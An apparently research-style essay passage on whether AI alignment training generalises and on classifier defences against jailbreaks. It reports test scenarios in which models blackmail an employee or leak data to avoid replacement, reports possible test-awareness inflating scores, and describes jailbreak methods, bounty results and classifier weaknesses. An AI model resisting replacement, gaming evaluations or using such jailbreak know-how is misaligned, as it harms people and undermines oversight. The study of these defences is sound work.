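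For example, suppose a model generally willing to harm people for its goals blackmails Kyle in half of all runs, while a trustworthy model does so in 1%. The chance of twenty runs without blackmail is about one in a million for the first model and 82% for the second, so a clean result would be strong evidence that the model is trustworthy. If the developer then trains both models on thousands of similar scenarios until each blackmails Kyle in 1% of runs, both have an 82% chance of a clean result, which is therefore no longer evidence about which kind of model the developer has. Antivirus companies did much the same to the VB100 award when they added a signature for every sample on the WildList.

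Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic has trained on synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero on the kind of test it was trained on, but in situations far from its training scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic had made many other changes to its training by the time it released those models, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the honeypots.

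Sonnet 4.5 also did unexpectedly well on Anthropic's wider set of alignment tests, where its measured rate of misalignment dropped to 0%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by researchers at Google DeepMind. A model can reach zero by behaving well or by recognising that it is being tested. For the pre-release audit, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested. Training on thousands of artificial dilemmas could plausibly teach a model to recognise them, but the 0% figure alone doesn't show that this happened.

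Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on test cases when the fault is narrow, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak, because testing on new examples of that jailbreak measures almost the whole problem. But blackmailing Kyle is one symptom of a fault that could appear in many other situations. They report no experiment on jailbreaks to support this judgement, though it fits the *CHASE* results, where training on PAIR jailbreaks worked well against PAIR and did little against other attacks.

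### Teaching the constitution through documents

If the advice worked because of the reasons it gave, a developer might teach those reasons directly. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and on documents Claude had written about the constitution, in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They then trained the models on a small set of ordinary chat transcripts. With a large collection of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is much higher than the 22% in the other experiments because this one measures only blackmail and starts from a base model without Claude's full safety training.

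Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and they described the character's thoughts as it set boundaries or dealt with criticism. None were about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them to the documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health matters, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have the same effect.

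Lowering a test score with documents takes a lot of training data. After training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, the blackmail rate was still 25%, whereas 3 million tokens of advice brought the honeypot average to about 1%, though from an easier starting point. But the documents resemble the test even less than the advice does, and in a smaller model their advantage persisted through later reinforcement learning against harmful behaviour.

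A model can also learn what the constitution says without adopting it. After this training, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Still, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they hadn't just memorised it.

One of the experiments did use refusal training. Anthropic's existing reinforcement learning mostly consisted of harmful requests or jailbreak attempts in plain chat. Kutasov and colleagues kept the requests the same but added descriptions of tools the model never needed and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which tried to make the harmful request seem acceptable. Adding these versions to the training mix made misbehaviour on the honeypots fall somewhat faster. Refusal training in more varied contexts therefore carried over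 a little to a different kind of misconduct, even though it included no examples of that misconduct.

### The same examples with different reasons

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) tested more directly whether stated reasons affect what a model learns from examples. A model spec is a document describing how a model should behave, like Anthropic's constitution. The method trains a base model on documents discussing the spec before training it on any examples of the behaviour.

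In the first experiment, two copies of Llama-3.1-8B were trained on documents about different specs. One spec attributed a preference for cream cheese over Brie to valuing affordability, and the other attributed the same preference to valuing American culture. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Since the conversations were identical, only the documents can explain the difference. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations generalized less well.

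The same method reduced misconduct by agents. Li and colleagues tested two open models in scenarios where a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The training examples of good behaviour were conversations with one question and one answer. When the models trained on the documents before these examples, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on either the documents or the examples alone reduced it much less. The imitation stage of deliberative alignment, used as the comparison, also left more misbehaviour in both models.

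The advantage shrank as Li and colleagues increased the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3-32B, examples that included written reasoning eventually did about as well without the documents as with them, and both methods approached zero. Their results were then too close to distinguish, so the documents may still have helped in ways the test didn't measure. On this evidence, explaining the reasons first mainly reduces how many examples a developer needs. The spec also dealt specifically with self-preservation and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, so, like the advice data, it was aimed at the fault being tested.

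Detailed rules turned out to help as well. Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many subrules until it was as long as the second. Both longer specs led to less misconduct than the short one. The explanations did better on one particular failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act:

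| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

The subrules resemble the components of a fine-grained harm metric, and here the extra detail improved behaviour in unfamiliar situations. But the models were trained on documents about the subrules and weren't rewarded for following each one, so the training didn't encourage them to satisfy a subrule's wording while ignoring its purpose.

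### Optimizing several safety tests at once

Training against safety tests can generalize if the tests are varied enough. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods for ten faults in small open models, including compliance with jailbreaks. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks per fault but never saw the test prompts. For each benchmark b, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

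$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values, the nth root of their product. If a method covers 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 0.53 but the geometric mean is 0. A method therefore can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on the others. Similarly, when a rubric requires several criteria together, a model can't make up for failing one by meeting the rest.

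For jailbreaks, the agents worked against three kinds of attack: strings of added characters, role-play and PAIR rewrites. The held-out test, StrongREJECT, used different jailbreaks and a different grader. The leading method beat the untrained model on this test for all ten faults. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

This doesn't contradict the experiments on Claude. Anthropic's test-like scenarios all had the same structure, whereas these agents had to improve on several different tests without copying any of them. The jailbreak result has a gap, because methods had to preserve mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following but didn't have to avoid over-refusal. The winning jailbreak method also lost around ten points on instruction following, which the check allowed because the samples were small.

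In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using scores from an automated audit to guide its choices. The resulting model scored 65% on that audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 had tested more than 50 solutions on this audit, so the score is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in other situations than the same score would be for a model that was never optimized for the audit.

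### Evidence from one company

Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, and Kutasov and colleagues report improvements. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. This is a general internal assessment, not a controlled comparison, but it covers a period when Anthropic was already using the better methods. The advice data may well generalize better than test-like scenarios and still fall far short of what a more capable agent needs.

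Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, training data and tests. Claude wrote the scenarios, gave the advice and rewrote it. In the audits by Chen and colleagues, a Claude model invented the situations and judged the behaviour. If Claude has a mistaken idea of good conduct, the training could spread that mistake and the judge could miss it. The experiments on Qwen and Llama show that the effect of stated reasons isn't limited to Claude, but they were also Anthropic research and Kutasov was one of the advisers, so they aren't an independent check.

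Kutasov and colleagues don't expect documents, stories or good advice to stop a model from learning to game its rewards if later reinforcement learning encourages it. This matters for harm metrics because a developer who teaches a model why it should refuse, and then rewards it for vague compliance, would still have to fix the reward.

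## Classifiers around language models that are updated as new attacks appear

Training a model to resist jailbreaks can damage its other abilities, and the developer has to repeat the training when new attacks appear. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and add an input classifier, which reads the request, and an output classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it. Software stops the exchange if either classifier's harm score is too high. When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer retrains the classifiers, much as Hotmail retrained its spam filter on daily labels. A bad update can block harmless requests or miss harmful ones, but it can't damage the model's other abilities, such as mathematics.

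Anthropic turned to these classifiers partly because refusal training had worked less well than it hoped. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that when a model was trained on successful attacks, the improvement often didn't carry over to other settings, such as from ordinary text to code. The paper gives no figures for this.

### Turning one attack into a thousand examples

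In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues studied how well a developer can block a kind of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples of it. They tested six kinds of jailbreak against three models, each protected by Meta's Llama Guard 2 as an input classifier. For each observed jailbreak, a language model summarised the strategy and applied it to other harmful requests, producing about 1,000 new prompts for each kind. Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones, then set its threshold to keep the refusal rate on harmless prompts about the same.

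With one observed example of each kind of attack, the success rate fell by 99.6% on new prompts of the same kinds and by 93.6% on altered versions of them. Attackers who altered a known method therefore kept 16 times as much of their original success rate as those who repeated it (6.4% versus 0.4%).

Much of the classifier's success came from the generated examples. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both tests when it trained only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, and 1.3% of the time when it trained with 1,000 generated examples of each kind. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to match the jailbreaks. These patterns did well against the original kinds but much worse against altered versions, as the narrow signatures in early antivirus products did.

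The altered versions still belonged to the six kinds of attack the classifier had seen, so the 93.6% doesn't measure how well it handles new kinds. Peng and colleagues had also prepared these versions in advance, and nobody attacked the updated classifier directly. A test using only jailbreaks invented after the update, similar to AV-Comparatives' tests with frozen signatures, would probably have given a lower figure. The over-refusal result also looks somewhat better than it should, because the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts.

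### Training data from a written policy

Constitutional Classifiers start from a policy rather than observed attacks. This policy, called a "constitution", lists allowed and forbidden kinds of content and is separate from the long document about Claude's character. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes school chemistry and the uses of common medicines.

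A language model without safety training writes requests for every item on the lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other steps remove accidental refusals, then translate, paraphrase and disguise the examples. A language model also writes new attacks from descriptions of known ones. Sharma and colleagues add harmless conversations collected from contractors. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the lists and generate a new training set without waiting for an attack. The allowed list is needed to limit over-refusal, because it gives the classifier examples of harmless questions on the same subjects as the harmful ones.

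The output classifier has to decide before the answer is complete. It calculates a score z at each token, which a function σ converts into a probability between 0 and 1. Its estimate after t tokens is the highest probability so far:

$$p_t = \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

The software stops the answer once this estimate passes the threshold. A maximum suits the task because a harmless sentence later on shouldn't cancel an alarm about text the user has already seen. In a check on 10,000 answers to attacks, the classifiers blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of the attempts the user had already seen harmful text.

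The training labels are simply harmful or harmless. Sharma and colleagues used a fine-grained metric only to grade what attackers obtained.

### What the first testers obtained

To build the metric, Sharma and colleagues collected answers to each forbidden question from a model without safety training and had a language model list the key information in them. A grader then counted how many of the listed items an attacker's answer contained. An answer succeeded if it scored at least half the average of the model without safety training.

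Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, although nine contained more than six such answers. No report contained more than five answers with full detail.

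Sharma and colleagues also report that the most successful reports mostly exploited the grading rubric instead of defeating the classifiers. Some drew out very long answers that collected points through length, which models also learned to do when trained on medical rubrics. The scores therefore probably overstate how much dangerous help the testers got. But the bounty paid out at half detail, so testers had little reason to look for better answers.

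A more serious problem is that this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. No company could deploy such a system, so thousands of hours of testing showed only that strong protection was possible with an unacceptably high refusal rate.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the testers' prompts against other versions of the system:

| System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
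| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low, probably because testers had often changed their questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. Safety training removed only about an eighth of the successes, and the classifiers removed nearly all the rest. If anything, the comparison understates the classifiers' contribution, because the testers had aimed their prompts at the system with both classifiers.

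An improved version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, was cheap enough and permissive enough to deploy. It blocked over 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used disguises absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Refusals rose by about 19 in a sample of 5,000 real conversations (0.38 percentage points), and computing costs rose by 23.7%. Refusals rose more for chemistry questions.

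This was an automated test, and people hadn't spent thousands of hours attacking the improved version. The test also wasn't fully held out, because Sharma and colleagues chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, which appears to include the attempts they called held-out.

### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's further testing in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They rebuilt the 2025 design with an acceptable refusal rate, and testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities. Each let testers get answers to more than five of eight target questions at half detail. With four of them, testers got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work. Earlier testing had found no universal jailbreak, but that result didn't carry over to a version that people could use.

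Some attacks on the older design also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly in normal use, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49.0% under another. The attackers would have received worse advice, but because the loss differed between the two attacks, someone might find another that reduces capability less.

The older output classifier judged each answer without seeing the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange, then looked for ways to make it cheaper:

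| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

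The last two designs check exchanges in two stages. The first stage blocks nothing and only selects exchanges for a closer look, so it can tolerate many false alarms and use a classifier that needs less compute. In the third design, adding this stage saved less compute than updating the larger classifier, which by itself cut compute to about a third. In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe that uses the protected model's internal activity. This adds almost no compute because the model has already produced that activity. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the system combines the two scores. This works better than combining two separate classifiers because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

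Training the probe presented a problem, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe must give a score at every token. An exchange that ends harmfully may begin harmlessly, and training shouldn't teach the probe that the beginning was dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the error at token t the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}},$$

where z is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens. If three positions score −4, −4 and 3, their weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so nearly all the training signal comes from the suspicious part. In a harmless exchange, the same formula heavily penalizes a single confident false alarm. Adding the weights and the averaging made the probe miss fewer attacks at the same refusal rate.

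The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the newer designs. A design with the older one's rate would average 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would have one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer designs together had 8 in almost a million queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one, so reading the whole exchange probably helped. The final design is clearly far cheaper than the two before it, but the evidence that it is safer is weak.

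The improvement in over-refusal is also smaller than the published comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the Cunningham team's own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. They had found none for the third design either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme that finds no such jailbreak therefore doesn't show that a system will withstand better-equipped attackers. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to them, and recommend regular testing by people.

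### Better protection where developers concentrated

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The experts keep changing their methods until something works, as an adaptive adversary would. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says they had succeeded against every system tested.

The effort needed to jailbreak leading systems for biological misuse had risen. One system took 10 minutes, because a publicly known jailbreak worked on it. Another, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI attributes progress of this kind to extra safety training, real-time monitoring such as Constitutional Classifiers, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. The comparison covers only two unnamed systems, so it shows that developers could make this progress but not that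 all of them did.

Other categories were much less well protected. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on AISI's work, puts the jailbreaking effort at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI found a similar gap within a single model, so differences between developers can't fully explain it. Even within one category, some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

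AISI gives two reasons for the difference. Some monitoring classifiers cover only one category, and categories with few legitimate uses are easier to block without refusing useful requests. The second reason suggests that some of the gap will remain even if developers put equal effort into every category. For example, many ordinary security tasks resemble attacks, so a strict cybersecurity classifier would interfere with more legitimate work than a strict biological weapons classifier.

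Making a model more capable doesn't seem to protect it from attacks. Across the models in a public attack competition, scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. AISI concludes that protection depends mostly on how much effort developers put into building and testing safeguards.

By 2026, at least one developer had stronger protection against cyber misuse than the 10-minute figure suggests. According to The Decoder, AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. That is close to the figure for the better-protected biological system of 2025, although the models and requests were different. AISI later found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 too, so stronger protection had made jailbreaks take longer to find but had not prevented them.

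Developers' defences still differed widely in July 2026, when the research organisation FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, but that jailbreaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Someone who wants harmful help can choose a weaker model, which limits the public benefit of one company's good classifier.

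That month Cisco, which sells security products, found that no major chatbot fully resisted questions about biological weapons. The highest success rate was 88%, according to Constantin (2026) in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. This doesn't necessarily contradict FAR.AI's result, because an attack can succeed on some questions without being reliable enough to pass FAR.AI's test. But it suggests that some products were still poorly protected even against biological misuse, the category where AISI saw the most progress.

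### Whether continual patching is enough

Peng and colleagues argue that rapid patching works best when each failure does little harm and the developer hears about it quickly. Bounties help because they encourage people to report a jailbreak before criminals find it. Many people who misuse models may also try a jailbreak on something minor first, which gives the developer a chance to notice it.

Suppose attackers find a new universal jailbreak every month, and the developer takes three days to notice and repair each one. The system is vulnerable for 36 days a year, or about 10% of the time. If criminals use it to write scam emails at a steady rate, patching prevents about 90% of the harm. But someone who needs only one afternoon of answers to build a weapon can wait for the next jailbreak. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single harmful answer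 can do great damage.

Whether one afternoon would be enough is disputed. Sharma and colleagues consider a project with 50 steps, in which a person completes each step 95% of the time with full help from a model and 50% of the time with half the detail. They assume, based on their most successful tester, that an attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half detail otherwise. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the average chance of completing the whole project falls by a factor of

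$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.77}\right)^{50} \approx 36{,}000.$$

The calculation assumes that one failed step ends the project. In practice, people can ask again or learn from a mistake, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, so the true reduction would be much smaller. If an attacker finds a universal jailbreak that gives full detail at every step, there is no reduction until the developer blocks it. It is still reasonable to argue that dangerous projects need many answers. That need is a reason to favour defences that make jailbreaks unreliable, and it gives the developer more chances to notice an attack in progress.

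Detection is the weaker part of the case for patching. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer afterwards, using checks too slow to run during the conversation. If those checks also miss the answer, the developer never learns there is anything to fix. The experts who beat Anthropic's two-stage system reported their findings, but a malicious group with the same skills would have kept quiet. The jailbreaks a developer knows about are therefore a biased sample, and a fall in reports could mean either better protection or attackers who hide better.

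A quick repair may also go untested. According to The Decoder, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards several times after AISI broke them, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that such an update would probably stop the same attack and most close variants, but they give much less reason to expect protection against the different method an attacker would try next.

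Continual patching seems adequate for scams and other frequent, visible misuse, and it is probably the most practical defence available. It is also worth having against biological weapons, but is not enough alone. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists monitoring as one of five current practices, along with removing dangerous material from the training data, safety training, restricting access, and testing before release. Removing the material has an advantage over patching because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model never learned, but AISI considers it unclear how precisely developers can do this.

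AISI argues more modestly that safeguards are useful even if they eventually fail, because strong protection on the most capable models can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. This gives governments and companies time to prepare. The delay ends when someone releases an equally capable model with downloadable weights, because users can switch off its classifiers and the developer can't patch the downloaded copies.
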